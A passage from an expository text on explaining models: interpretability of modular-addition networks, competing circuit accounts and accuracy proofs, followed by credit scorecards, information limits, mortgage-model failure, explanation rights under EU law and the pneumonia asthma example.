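However, the proof is about the formula, which the network only approximates. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) narrows the gap with a theorem about a simpler kind of network. If that network's weights are cosines with suitably related random phases, the probability that it gives the right answer tends to 1 as it gets wider. Trained weights don't have exactly this form either. The surest way to check the actual network's accuracy is to run all 12,769 sums, which requires no understanding of how it works. The mechanism explains why the sums come out right, including those that weren't in the training data.

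The convention that a given token stands for a given number still has to come from outside the network, which receives each number only as a position in a list. Suppose we rename every number as its double modulo 5, so that 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 become 0, 2, 4, 1 and 3. The sum 3 + 4 = 2 then becomes 1 + 3 = 4, which is also correct. The same renaming works modulo 113 with any multiplier from 1 to 112. Someone who had only the weights could therefore discover that the network adds modulo 113, but not which token stands for 1.

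This is like the circuit that was an AND gate under one labelling and an OR gate under another, except that here most labellings fail. If we swapped only the names of 3 and 4, the network's answer to 3 + 1 would read as 5. Inspection narrows an enormous number of possible namings to 112, and the researchers chose one of those by convention. Even then, the tokens could stand for seats on a Ferris wheel instead of numbers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports similar sine and cosine products inside a model whose inputs and outputs are pictures. There too, people decided which class of pictures counts as which number.

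### Clocks and pizzas

Networks can learn different ways to add. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59. They call the method above the *Clock* and describe a second one, the *Pizza*, which starts from the same circle. A Pizza network finds the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle and doubles that point's angle, instead of adding the two numbers' angles.

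In the earlier example of 3 + 4 modulo 5, the point halfway between 216 and 288 degrees is at 252 degrees. Doubling this gives 504 degrees, which is the same direction as 144 degrees, the direction of 2. But the halfway point lies inside the circle, and its distance from the centre depends on how far apart the two numbers are, so the score becomes |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). The table compares 3 + 4 with 0 + 2, which has the same answer.

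| Candidate answer | Clock, either sum | Pizza, 3 + 4 | Pizza, 0 + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.809 | −0.655 | −0.250 |
| 1 | 0.309 | 0.250 | 0.095 |
| **2** | **1** | **0.809** | **0.309** |
| 3 | 0.309 | 0.250 | 0.095 |
| 4 | −0.809 | −0.655 | −0.250 |

Both methods give 2 the highest score, but with the Pizza method its lead is much smaller for 0 + 2, because 0 and 2 are nearly opposite each other on the circle and their halfway point is close to the centre. Zhong and colleagues could tell the two kinds of network apart by checking whether the right answer's score varied with *a* − *b*. When they left a Pizza network with only one of its circles, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, and it failed completely for certain values of *a* − *b*.

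A network's design largely determined which method it learned. A transformer has an *attention* step, which controls how much each token contributes to the result and makes it easy to multiply inputs together. Networks with full attention tended to become Clocks, and those with attention fixed at a constant tended to become Pizzas. More worryingly for anyone inspecting the networks, only 34 per cent of those with one layer, and between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers, passed the researchers' strict test for having circles. The rest arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left detailed analysis of those for later.

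A held-out test could not have revealed any of this, since Clocks and Pizzas can both get every sum right. The variety of methods doesn't count against inspection if inspection can tell them apart, but it does mean we can't assume a network uses a method just because another network trained on the same task does.

The 95 per cent fit that Nanda and colleagues reported doesn't by itself show that their network is a Clock. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found that the Clock formula accounted for 98 per cent of the variance in a supposed Pizza network's scores, and the Pizza formula for only 86 per cent. A second set of waves, at twice the frequency, compensated for the Pizza's weak spots. Removing a frequency doesn't settle the question either, because a Pizza network also performs worse without its circles. Stronger evidence for a Clock comes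 from Zhong and colleagues, who found the Clock's pattern in networks with full attention, like the one Nanda and colleagues used.

Yip and colleagues also argue that the earlier work described what went into the layer of neurons and what came out, but not how the neurons turned one into the other. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires such explanations to follow the causes step by step "without any unexplained gaps", and by that standard the explanation of even the field's best-understood example was incomplete. For Pizza networks, Yip and colleagues propose that the neurons approximate the area under a curve. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the total area, which by calculus is proportional to cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). The measured error was 3 to 5 per cent, but from the weights alone, without running every sum, they could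 prove only an upper bound of 48 to 70 per cent, depending on the frequency.

Later work has mostly found the same family of methods. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks trained with several different learning rules all fell on the Clock side of Zhong and colleagues' measure. In *Assign and Add* (2026), a model that did a larger task contained a neuron that matched the predicted wave for frequency 11 almost perfectly. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes the finished two-layer network as taking a kind of majority vote among frequencies. It also explains that frequencies compete within each neuron during training, and that the neuron's random starting weights determine which one dominates. The finished weights therefore show which frequencies the network uses, but explaining why it uses those requires looking at the start of training.

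### Several accounts of one network

A more serious problem would arise if two incompatible accounts fitted the *same* network equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in networks so small that they could list the possible accounts by computer. Their main example computes XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. (This is addition modulo 2.)

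There are many ways to build XOR from simpler gates. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether the first is 1 without the second, or the second without the first. These procedures always give the same answer but have different intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They first looked for circuits that still computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They found 85, and each could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average. Then they took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where the intermediate steps could be. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

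They had already ignored trivial differences, such as swapping 0 and 1. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000.

Some of these accounts conflict less than they seem to. Many of the 85 circuits may be redundant, each sufficient if the others were disabled, like two staircases to the same roof. A description of one such circuit can then be true, as long as it doesn't claim that the circuit is the only one. Redundancy doesn't reconcile the hundreds of readings of a single circuit, though.

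A better reply is that XOR gives an inspector very little to go on. It has only four possible inputs (apart from random noise that the researchers added), so a wrong guess about an intermediate step has only four chances to fail. An account of the modular-addition network has to fit 12,769 sums and 1.4 million scores. Méloux and colleagues' own results partly support this reply, since the number of accounts fell as they trained the same small network on more gates at once, up to four. They accept that large models might not have the problem, but think that anyone who claims this has to show it.

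Méloux and colleagues also discuss whether we need a single account of a network. An account that lets us predict and control the network may be enough for many purposes. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms and make the same predictions. For those who want one true account, Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as having to justify leaving out any part of the network. In their experiments, choosing the simplest account still left more than one candidate.

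Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) raise a different difficulty in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They examine *causal abstraction*, a framework whose supporters hope it will keep researchers from telling "just-so" stories about networks, as *Causal Abstraction* (2023) calls them. Suppose someone claims that certain activations in an adding network store the first number. We can test this by activation patching: we run the network on 3 + 4, but replace those activations with the ones from a run on 1 + 4. If the claim is right, the answer should change from 7 to 5. Under causal abstraction, a network counts as implementing an algorithm if such swaps always have the effect the algorithm predicts.

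To make the swap, a researcher needs a mapping from activations to the algorithm's variables. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the mapping can be as complicated as we like, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm. One assumption is that different inputs still produce different activations. Roughly, this means the activations still identify the input, so a powerful enough mapping can compute the algorithm's variables from them. They demonstrated this with randomly weighted language models, using the task of completing sentences like "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave a book to" with the right name. The models couldn't do the task at all, but they matched an algorithm for it in 100 per cent of the swaps.

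The problem doesn't arise if we allow only *linear* mappings, which multiply activations by fixed numbers and add up the results. But this restriction leads to the dilemma in Sutter and colleagues' title: they point to growing evidence that networks store some information in non-linear ways, which a linear mapping would miss.

The account by Nanda and colleagues is fairly safe from this objection. Its ten patterns are linear, and there is good reason to look for linear patterns at that point in the network because the final step from neurons to scores is also linear. Anything stored there in a more complicated form could not affect the scores in the way the account requires. This reason does not apply in the middle of a large model, where many non-linear steps follow.

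### Proofs of accuracy

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used mechanistic accounts of neural networks to prove claims about the networks' performance. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92 per cent of the time on average. Their attention step gives each number about 3.4 times the weight of the number just below it, so the largest dominates, and the network then copies the number with the most weight.

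There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible rows of four numbers. Running a network on all of them proves how accurate it is, but takes an enormous number of operations. A proof that uses the mechanism can be much shorter. Attention takes weighted averages, and Gross and colleagues showed that if such a network is right on certain simple rows, with at most three different numbers in each, it must also be right on the mixed rows related to them. A computer then has to check only the simple rows. Even shorter proofs use more of the mechanism, for example by treating all sufficiently small numbers alike.

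| Proof | Operations, roughly | Accuracy it guarantees (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every row | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simple rows | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |

The networks are the same in all three rows of the table. The guarantees get weaker because a proof has to allow for the worst case in anything the account leaves out, and small worst-case errors in several parts of a network can multiply until the guarantee is worthless. But the savings in computation grow quickly with longer inputs. For finding the largest of 20 numbers, running every row would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, while the simple-row method guaranteed 88.4 per cent accuracy in under two minutes.

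Such proofs make the previous problem less serious. If a proof is valid, the network is at least 95 per cent accurate, whether or not the account that inspired the proof is the only one that fits. We can also use the proofs to grade accounts. Gross and colleagues found that, for proofs of the same length, more faithful accounts tended to give better guarantees, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method as a general test of mechanistic explanations. The method should also count against the extravagant mappings that Sutter and colleagues warn about, since a proof that relied on such a mapping would have to include it, which would make the proof very long. Two incompatible accounts could still do equally well.

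Every guarantee in the table assumes that all rows of four numbers are equally likely. That assumption matters even for arithmetic, because the copying step doesn't favour the right answer for some numbers below about 7. Only about 1 in 7,000 random rows consists entirely of numbers that small, so the flaw hardly affects the average. But someone who used the network only to compare numbers from 0 to 6 could find it wrong far more often than they would expect from the guarantee.

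Even with the same weights, how much information an answer carries depends on the inputs. If all sums modulo 113 are equally likely, a correct answer gives about 6.8 bits of information about the sum. If people only ever ask for 3 + 4, the answer gives none, because it was already certain.

For these tasks, we can calculate the right answer for any input. Gross and colleagues state their general theorem for pairs of inputs and correct labels, so in principle it also covers a credit scorer. But a credit scorer's correct label is whether the person repaid, which nobody can calculate from a loan application. A bank could prove that its program was accurate on a database of past loans by running it on all of them, but that would be an ordinary test result, which may not hold when borrowers change.

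## A credit scorecard that anyone can read

Lucie's difficulty with SmartCredit may come from its number of weights. If she could follow the calculation, perhaps she would see why its results correlate with repayment. Lenders have long used a method simple enough to test this idea. It is called *logistic regression*, and *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* (Kiefer and Mayock, 2020) calls it the traditional workhorse of consumer credit modelling. A program multiplies each fact about an applicant by a fixed number and adds up the results. A lender can convert those fixed numbers into whole points and print them in a table called a *scorecard*. A clerk can then work out anyone's score with a pencil and see every step of the calculation.

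### Twenty points double the odds

A scorecard's total usually stands for the *odds* of repaying, which are the number of borrowers who repay for each one who defaults. The formula is:

score = offset + factor × ln(odds of repaying)

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm, which turns multiplication into addition, so doubling the odds always adds the same number of points. The lender chooses the factor and the offset for convenience. For 20 points to double the odds, the factor must be 20/ln 2, or about 28.9. For a score of 600 to mean odds of 30 to 1, the offset must be about 501.9. Then 620 means 60 to 1, 640 means 120 to 1 and 580 means 15 to 1. A score of 550 means about 5.3 to 1, or roughly 16 defaults in every 100 loans.

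Choosing the factor and offset is like choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit. A lender could add 100 to every score without changing how applicants rank. But the points for each fact about an applicant come from data on old loans. Suppose a bank has records of 10,000 past borrowers, some of whom had missed a payment on another debt in the year before they applied.

| Past borrowers | Repaid | Defaulted | Odds | Score |
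|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9,000 | 1,000 | 9 to 1 | 565 |
| With a missed payment | 900 | 400 | 2.25 to 1 | 525 |
| With no missed payment | 8,100 | 600 | 13.5 to 1 | 577 |

Everyone starts with 565 points. The odds for people with a missed payment are a quarter of the overall odds, which is two halvings, so a missed payment costs 40 points. A clean record multiplies the odds by 1.5 and earns 12. (With many facts, adding up points found in this way would count overlapping evidence twice, since people who miss card payments often miss loan payments too. Logistic regression avoids this by fitting all the points together.)

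A reader of this scorecard can see exactly why someone with a missed payment gets 525, but not why people with low scores default more often. The −40 for a missed payment is the bank's record of how often such borrowers defaulted, converted into points. If past borrowers with missed payments had repaid *more* often than others, the same procedure would have given them extra points. To explain the link between scores and default, we would need to know why people who have missed one payment tend to miss others, perhaps because they have lost a job or don't open their post.

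Reading the scorecard is still useful because it shows which regularities the lender is relying on. If most of the points come from missed payments, a reader knows to ask whether missed payments still predict default as well as they used to, and if most come from shoe size, whether shoe size predicts default at all.

### Two towns with one scorecard

*Mutual information* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a yes-or-no matter with probability *p*, such as whether a borrower will default, the uncertainty in bits is:

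*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

This is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 bits for a certainty. The mutual information between the score *S* and repayment *Y* is the uncertainty about repayment before we know the score, minus the average uncertainty afterwards:

*I*(*S*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *S*)

Suppose a bank uses the same scorecard in two towns, Aldham and Barrow, and, as an experiment, lends to everyone who applies. To keep the arithmetic simple, the scorecard's only entry is missed payments, so it gives only two scores, low and high. In each town, 1,000 applicants score low and 1,000 score high.

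| Town | Low scorers who default | High scorers who default | All who default | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aldham | 300 (30%) | 50 (5%) | 350 (17.5%) | 0.085 bits |
| Barrow | 175 (17.5%) | 175 (17.5%) | 350 (17.5%) | 0 bits |

In Aldham, the uncertainty before anyone sees a score is *H*(0.175), or 0.669 bits. Afterward, it is 0.881 bits for a low scorer and 0.286 bits for a high scorer, which average 0.584. Seeing the score therefore reduces the uncertainty by 0.085 bits on average. In Barrow, the uncertainty is 0.669 bits whatever the score, so the reduction is 0.

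A low score in Aldham leaves the bank *less* certain about whether an applicant will default than it was before, because 30 per cent is nearer to an even chance than 17.5 per cent. The information comes from the high scores. The score provides only 0.085 bits, but the bank could cut its default rate from 17.5 per cent to 5 by lending only to high scorers.

Barrow might have become this way because its post office lost bills at random, so careful and careless people missed payments equally often. The completed application forms in the two towns could be identical. An inspector with the program and all 4,000 forms could not tell which town was which, because the towns differ only in who later repaid.

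An inspector who reads only the program can put an upper limit on how much information its scores carry about repayment. If the program gives everyone the same score, the score carries no information in any town. If it has only two possible scores, they carry at most 1 bit. But for every scorecard there is some possible population, like Barrow's, in which the scores carry no information. The inspector therefore can't prove that the scores carry any information about repayment without facts about borrowers.

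### What a formula cannot add

A theorem called the *data-processing inequality* sets a limit from the other direction. Let *X* be everything on an applicant's form, and suppose the program computes the score from *X* by a fixed formula. Then:

*I*(*S*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*)

The score can't carry more information about repayment than the form does. To prove this, we take the information that the form and the score together carry about repayment, and split it in two ways:

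*I*(*X*; *Y*) + *I*(*S*; *Y* | *X*) = *I*(*S*; *Y*) + *I*(*X*; *Y* | *S*)

The second term on the left is what the score adds for someone who already has the form. It is 0, because she could work out the score herself. The last term on the right is what the form adds for someone who already has the score. It can't be negative, so *I*(*S*; *Y*) can't be larger than *I*(*X*; *Y*).

A formula can easily lose information. Suppose that 500 of Aldham's 1,000 low scorers are recent graduates, and that only 50 of them default, compared with 250 of the other 500. The forms record graduation, but the scorecard doesn't use it. A bank that used both the score and graduation could get 0.159 bits about repayment, nearly twice the 0.085 that the score carries alone. If nothing else on the forms bears on repayment, no formula could get more than 0.159 bits from them.

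Training sets the points using thousands of old loans, which makes the score useful to a reader. A loan officer in her first week might learn little from a form with forty answers on it and a great deal from the score. But the score carries no more information about repayment than the form does, because mutual information depends on how forms and repayments go together among applicants, not on what anyone has worked out about them. In the same way, translating a Finnish weather forecast helps an English speaker who can't read Finnish, although the translator adds nothing about the weather.

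Inspection is useful for explaining how a model loses information. An inspector can see that Aldham's scorecard has no line for graduates, or that a faulty program reads the wrong column of the form, and with the loan records she can calculate how many bits are lost as a result. But inspecting the model can't explain why the forms held any information about repayment in the first place.

### When the lenders changed

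Something like a move from Aldham towards Barrow happened to American mortgage models in the 2000s. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, studied subprime mortgages, which mostly went to people with recent credit problems. (The figures below come from their working paper of the same title, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009).) Lenders *securitized* many of these loans, which means they sold them to investors, who then bore the loss if a borrower defaulted. The share of new subprime loans that lenders securitized rose from about 30 per cent in 1997 to almost 85 per cent in 2006.

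Rajan and colleagues distinguish *hard* information, such as a credit score or the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, from *soft* information, which a lender can't easily document for anyone else. A loan officer might learn from an interview that the applicant's job is at risk, or notice that somebody has inflated the valuation of the house. Collecting soft information costs money, and a lender has much less reason to pay for it if it sells the loan instead of keeping it, because investors can't check the information and so won't pay extra for it.

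Suppose that 100 applicants look the same on paper. Eighty have secure jobs, and 5 per cent of them would default. The other 20 are about to lose their jobs, and half of them would default. If a lender interviews everyone and turns those 20 away, 4 of its 80 borrowers default, which is 5 per cent. If it stops interviewing, it lends to all 100, and 14 default. A default model fitted to the lender's records from when it held interviews will still predict 5 per cent after the interviews stop, when the actual rate is 14 per cent.

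The researchers found signs that lenders did stop looking at soft information. In 1997, borrowers' credit scores and loan-to-value ratios accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in lenders' interest rates. By 2006, they accounted for almost 50 per cent. Something else had affected rates in the early years, plausibly soft information, though only the lenders could observe it.

They then fitted a logistic regression to loans from 1997 to 2000 and used it, unchanged, to predict which later loans would default within two years. It underestimated the default rate for every year from 2001 to 2006, and the error generally grew. Of the loans made in 2004, 13.9 per cent defaulted, 7.8 percentage points more than the model predicted. On the scorecard above, that would be like giving the average borrower about 26 points too many.

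Falling house prices are the obvious rival explanation, and they surely made things worse for loans from 2005 and 2006. But the national house-price index didn't drop below its level of two years earlier until August 2007, so loans from 2004 and before had mostly escaped the fall by the end of their two years. The researchers also refitted the model each year on all earlier loans and let it use the actual change in house prices over the two years *after* each loan, which no forecaster could have known. About half of the error remained.

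Two comparisons support their account more directly. When they used the earliest loans to predict defaults on low-documentation loans from 1999 and 2000, before securitization took off, the average error was close to zero. From 2003 on, the errors were larger for borrowers who had given little documentation of their income than for those who had documented it fully, and an interview would have mattered most for the first group. The two groups lived in much the same places, so local house prices should have affected both.

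People who borrow a larger share of a house's value should be riskier. The fitted model predicted slightly more risk for them when their loans were fully documented, but less risk when their loans were low-documentation. Rajan and colleagues suggest that the interest rate, which was also in the model, had absorbed some of the effect. They also suggest that lenders in those years had questioned low-documentation borrowers with large loans especially hard, so the ones who were approved were safer than they looked. A careful reader of the model would have noticed the reversal, but could not have learned from the model about the questioning that may have caused it.

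In the University of Michigan's *Subprime mortgage crisis*, Rajan makes the general point that when incentives change, so does "the link between the data and predicted outcomes". Economists call this the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued that statistical relationships can break down when people change their behaviour in response to a new policy.

Kiefer and Mayock doubt that securitization fully explains why default models fail. They used a much broader set of mortgages from 2004 to 2016, including loans that lenders kept. Models fitted to one period predicted badly in others, even after 2008, when the private market for securitized mortgages had nearly vanished. They think the models failed because the relationship between the facts on an application and what later pushes people into default changes over time. For instance, a large loan on a house is much riskier if prices are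 about to fall. Their results show that default models can fail without a boom in securitization, but the comparison of loans with more and less documentation still suggests that securitization did harm in the early 2000s.

Kiefer and Mayock also tested a less readable method, the *random forest*, which combines the results of many decision trees. It failed too, so readability neither caused the problem nor prevented it. Fitting the models to loans from both good and bad years generally made logistic regression more stable but did little for the random forest.

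Refitting a model on recent loans helps, as the yearly refitting in the mortgage study did, but it also creates what Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, calls *update opacity*, meaning that users can't understand how or why an update has changed what a system does. With a scorecard, anyone can compare the old and new tables and see that a missed payment now lowers the score by 25 points instead of 40, but explaining why the deduction is smaller requires information about borrowers and lenders.

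### Thin files

A scorecard can also carry more information about some groups of people than others in the same year. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) tested VantageScore 3.0, a widely used American credit score, with records from a panel of 50 million consumers.

No lender can observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the mortgage. Dropping rejected applicants could distort the comparison, because lenders don't reject people at random. So Blattner and Nelson checked whether each applicant, approved or rejected, fell at least 90 days behind on some other debt, such as a credit card or car loan, in the two years after applying.

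One of their measures was the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen person who repays has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who defaults, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC would be about 0.72 in Aldham and 0.5 in Barrow. The other measure was the *R*² of a straight line fitted to scores and the log odds of default, which is close to a direct test of the scorecard formula.

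| Group | AUC, compared with other applicants | *R*², compared with other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Minority applicants | 7% lower | 18% lower |
| Applicants in the lowest quarter by income | 9% lower | 16% lower |

The line was also flatter for these groups. On the scorecard above, 20 extra points would less than double their odds of repaying, even if they doubled the odds for applicants as a whole. Someone who read "20 points double the odds" in the scorecard's manual couldn't tell. The flatter line doesn't imply that the scores are too low, or too high, for everyone in the group. Blattner and Nelson's simulations produced similar patterns from random noise alone, as long as the groups' underlying risks differed.

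The noise could come from the model or from the records. American lenders may not use race in a scoring model, so they must use the same formula for everyone, and it may fit the majority best because most past loans went to them. Blattner and Nelson call this *modelling bias*. Alternatively, some applicants' credit files may contain less information about them. A *thin file* lists few loans or only a short history. Blattner and Nelson call this *data bias*, although they point out that neither problem necessarily pushes scores up or down on average.

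To find out which mattered more, they built their own models from the records of 364,979 mortgage applicants, using logistic regression and two machine-learning methods. The machine-learning models used 219 facts from each credit file. Overall, these models predicted about as well as the commercial score, and they had the same weakness for minority and low-income applicants. The researchers then trained a separate model for each group, which a lender could not lawfully do. They also tried giving each group equal influence over a shared model. Neither change narrowed the gap much.

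Differences in the credit files explained much more of the gap. About half of it was associated with sparse records, past defaults, and little variety in the types of credit people had used. Most of the rest was among people with no recorded defaults. Blattner and Nelson think that some lenders don't report missed payments to the credit bureaus, and that default may also be harder to predict in some groups, for example because their incomes are less stable.

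This is the data-processing inequality in practice. No formula can extract more information about repayment than a file holds. The experiment doesn't prove that the files were the limit, because a better method might find something that all three missed. But readable and less readable methods fell short in much the same way, which is good evidence that they were. The groups are also somewhat uncertain, because the researchers inferred minority status from people's names and addresses and took incomes from a credit bureau's estimates.

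Using a separate model of mortgage lenders' decisions, Blattner and Nelson estimate that the random error in minority applicants' scores was 2.2 times as large as in other applicants' scores. Their results suggest that making the scores equally precise would shrink the gap in approval rates by up to half. Lenders would need better records to do this, rather than a better formula. But people without loans can't easily build up a record of repaying them, so being refused a loan helps keep their credit records thin. Reading every line of the scoring program would not reveal this effect.

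### The customer who was refused a phone contract

Lucie might reply that she doesn't care about bits or *R*². She wants to know what counted against her and whether the bank made a mistake. European law gives applicants some right to know this, and a recent case depended on whether handing over a formula would satisfy that right.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case at the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned an Austrian woman known as CK. A mobile phone company refused her a contract worth €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-assessment firm, had automatically rated her credit standing as too poor. *Explaining Explainability* (Bauer, Gill and colleagues, 2025) reports that she later got a score that rated her credit standing as very good. The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved".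 Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic facts equal weight.

An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but CK struggled to get the ruling enforced. A court in Vienna asked an expert what the firm would have to disclose. His list amounted to a scorecard: the facts about CK that the firm had used, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each fact, and the ranges within which different answers received the same value. So that she could check these, he also wanted the firm to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

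The Court of Justice took a different approach in February 2025. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm must explain the procedure it actually applied so that CK can understand which of her data it used and how. The court held that the "mere communication of an algorithm" is not concise or intelligible enough to do this. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, a legal summary, adds that describing every step would fail for the same reason. The court suggested that it might be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If a firm claims the information includes trade secrets, it must show them to a court or data-protection authority, which decides how much the applicant may see.

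This standard is easy to meet for the scorecard above, though demanding for a large neural network. If the pass mark is 560 and Lucie scored 525, the bank can tell her that without the missed payment she would have scored 577 and got the loan. She could work that out herself from the table, so the court's objection to bare algorithms seems weak when the algorithm is a few lines of addition.

*Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (Taylor, 2023) gives a philosophical account of why such an answer is useful. We can at least partly explain an event by naming factors without which it wouldn't have happened. An applicant who knows these factors may be able to change them or challenge the decision as unfair.

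Something that changes a person's score may have no effect on whether they repay. Suppose the scorecard gives 15 points for five years at the same address, and Lucie missed the pass mark by 10 because she had just moved. The bank can truthfully tell her that she would have passed if she hadn't moved. But staying might not have made her any more likely to repay. Perhaps people with secure jobs both move less and repay more, and moving itself has no effect on repayment. An economist who discovered this would have explained part of the score's link with repayment, but the discovery wouldn't help Lucie with her next application.

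An applicant may also be owed more than an explanation of why the score predicts repayment. The personal data on the Austrian expert's list included date of birth, address and sex. CK could object to being marked down for her sex even if sex predicted repayment well, and evidence that the score was accurate would not answer her objection. Taylor thinks that people often want *reasons* of this kind, which may be impossible to extract from an automated system, and recommends judging such systems more by their outcomes. A scorecard gives Lucie something in between. Its makers had a statistical reason for the 40 points, but it is a moral question whether what happened to 1,300 strangers is a good enough reason to refuse her.

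### Publishing the formula

Germany's best-known credit bureau, SCHUFA, has been at the centre of the same debate. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains a 2023 ruling by the Court of Justice. Under that ruling, a bureau's score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. A bureau therefore can't avoid the rules on automated decisions by saying that it only supplies a number and the bank decides. In 2025, SCHUFA announced a simplified score based on twelve criteria, with points that people could add up for themselves.

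With a public scorecard, Lucie could answer many of her questions about her own result. Publishing it could also change the link between scores and repayment, for better or worse. People who start paying on time because they learn that late payments lower their scores may become better borrowers. Others may keep an old credit card in a drawer because they learn that it earns points, which raises their scores without making them more likely to repay. In the mortgage study, lenders adapted to what investors could see, and the reported facts then predicted default less well. Applicants might adapt similarly to a published scorecard.

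Publishing a scorecard also doesn't prove that the lender uses it. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), the computer scientist Joshua Kroll and colleagues argued that disclosing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for holding automated decisions to account. Most people can't read code, and even experts often can't tell from it what a program will do. When a system has learned its rule from data, the code may reveal little about that rule. Someone who reads the published code also has no guarantee that it produced her result.

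Only the last of these problems applies to a simple scorecard. Lucie can check her own score by adding up the points, but she can't check whether the bank secretly takes 10 points off everyone from another district, because she doesn't have their forms. The Austrian expert's list of other scores was meant to address a similar worry. Kroll and colleagues proposed using cryptography. Before making any decisions, a bank could lodge a sealed copy of its scoring rule that it can't later alter without detection. It could then prove that each score came from that rule without revealing the rule or anybody's data.

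Such a proof would show Lucie that the bank had applied the same rule to her as to everyone else, which is part of what it owes her. A bank in Barrow could provide such a proof for all 2,000 applicants, even though its scores carry no information about who will repay.

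## A pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective

Reading a scorecard shows which regularities a lender relies on, but not why they hold. In one medical project, the same kind of reading exposed a regularity that could have led to deaths if doctors had relied on it. In the mid-1990s, researchers tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Doctors could then admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home, which is safer for them and cheaper.

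*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) describes an earlier study in which neural networks predicted pneumonia patients' risk of death most accurately. On one set of patients, their AUC for ranking patients by risk was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. But the researchers decided not to try the networks on real patients. A less accurate system, which produced rules that people could read, had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. The researchers thought the networks had certainly learned the same pattern, although nobody had found it in their weights.

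### A graph for every fact

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the datasets with a more accurate kind of readable model. The dataset held the records of 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (about 11 per cent) had died. Each record listed 46 facts, such as the patient's age, blood test results and chest X-ray findings. The researchers trained the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352.

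In logistic regression, every extra year of age adds the same amount to the log odds of death. A *generalised additive model* lets that amount vary along a curve:

log odds of death = β₀ + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(asthma) + *f*₃(heart rate) + …

β₀ sets the average risk, and training gives each *f* whatever shape best fits the records. Anyone can plot a curve and see how much each value adds to the log odds. An average patient with a 10 per cent risk has log odds of ln(1/9), or about −2.2. A term of −0.7 halves the odds, lowering the risk to about 5 per cent, while a term of +0.7 doubles them, raising it to about 18 per cent. The full model also includes terms for ten pairs of facts, such as age and cancer together, bringing the total to 56 graphs.

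| Method | AUC on the held-out patients |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 |
| Additive model | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 |

LogitBoost, like a random forest, combines many small models and is hard to read. The two additive models did best, but the differences are small. The table has no neural network, but according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the summary of a talk on this work, the new model was as accurate as the best networks from the 1990s.

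Some of the graphs reflected record-keeping more than pneumonia. The heart-rate curve had a strange shape, so Caruana and colleagues checked the data and found that 91 per cent of patients had a recorded rate of 0 and none had a rate between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently entered 0 when the rate was normal or unmeasured. Patients without a result for one blood test had a lower predicted risk, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look well. Predicted risk also jumped at age 67. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may have changed people's activity or health insurance, but say such details could also come from overfitting or from correlations with other factors.

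The graph for asthma showed the pattern from the 1990s again. Having asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk of death.

### Why asthma predicted survival

Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than other pneumonia patients. At home, they would have been in much more danger than the others. Some invented figures show how both can be true:

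| Patients | Die with the care hospitals gave them | Would die at home |
|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 5% | 25% |
| Without asthma | 11% | 15% |

The database could supply only figures like those in the middle column, but doctors deciding whom to send home needed those in the right column.

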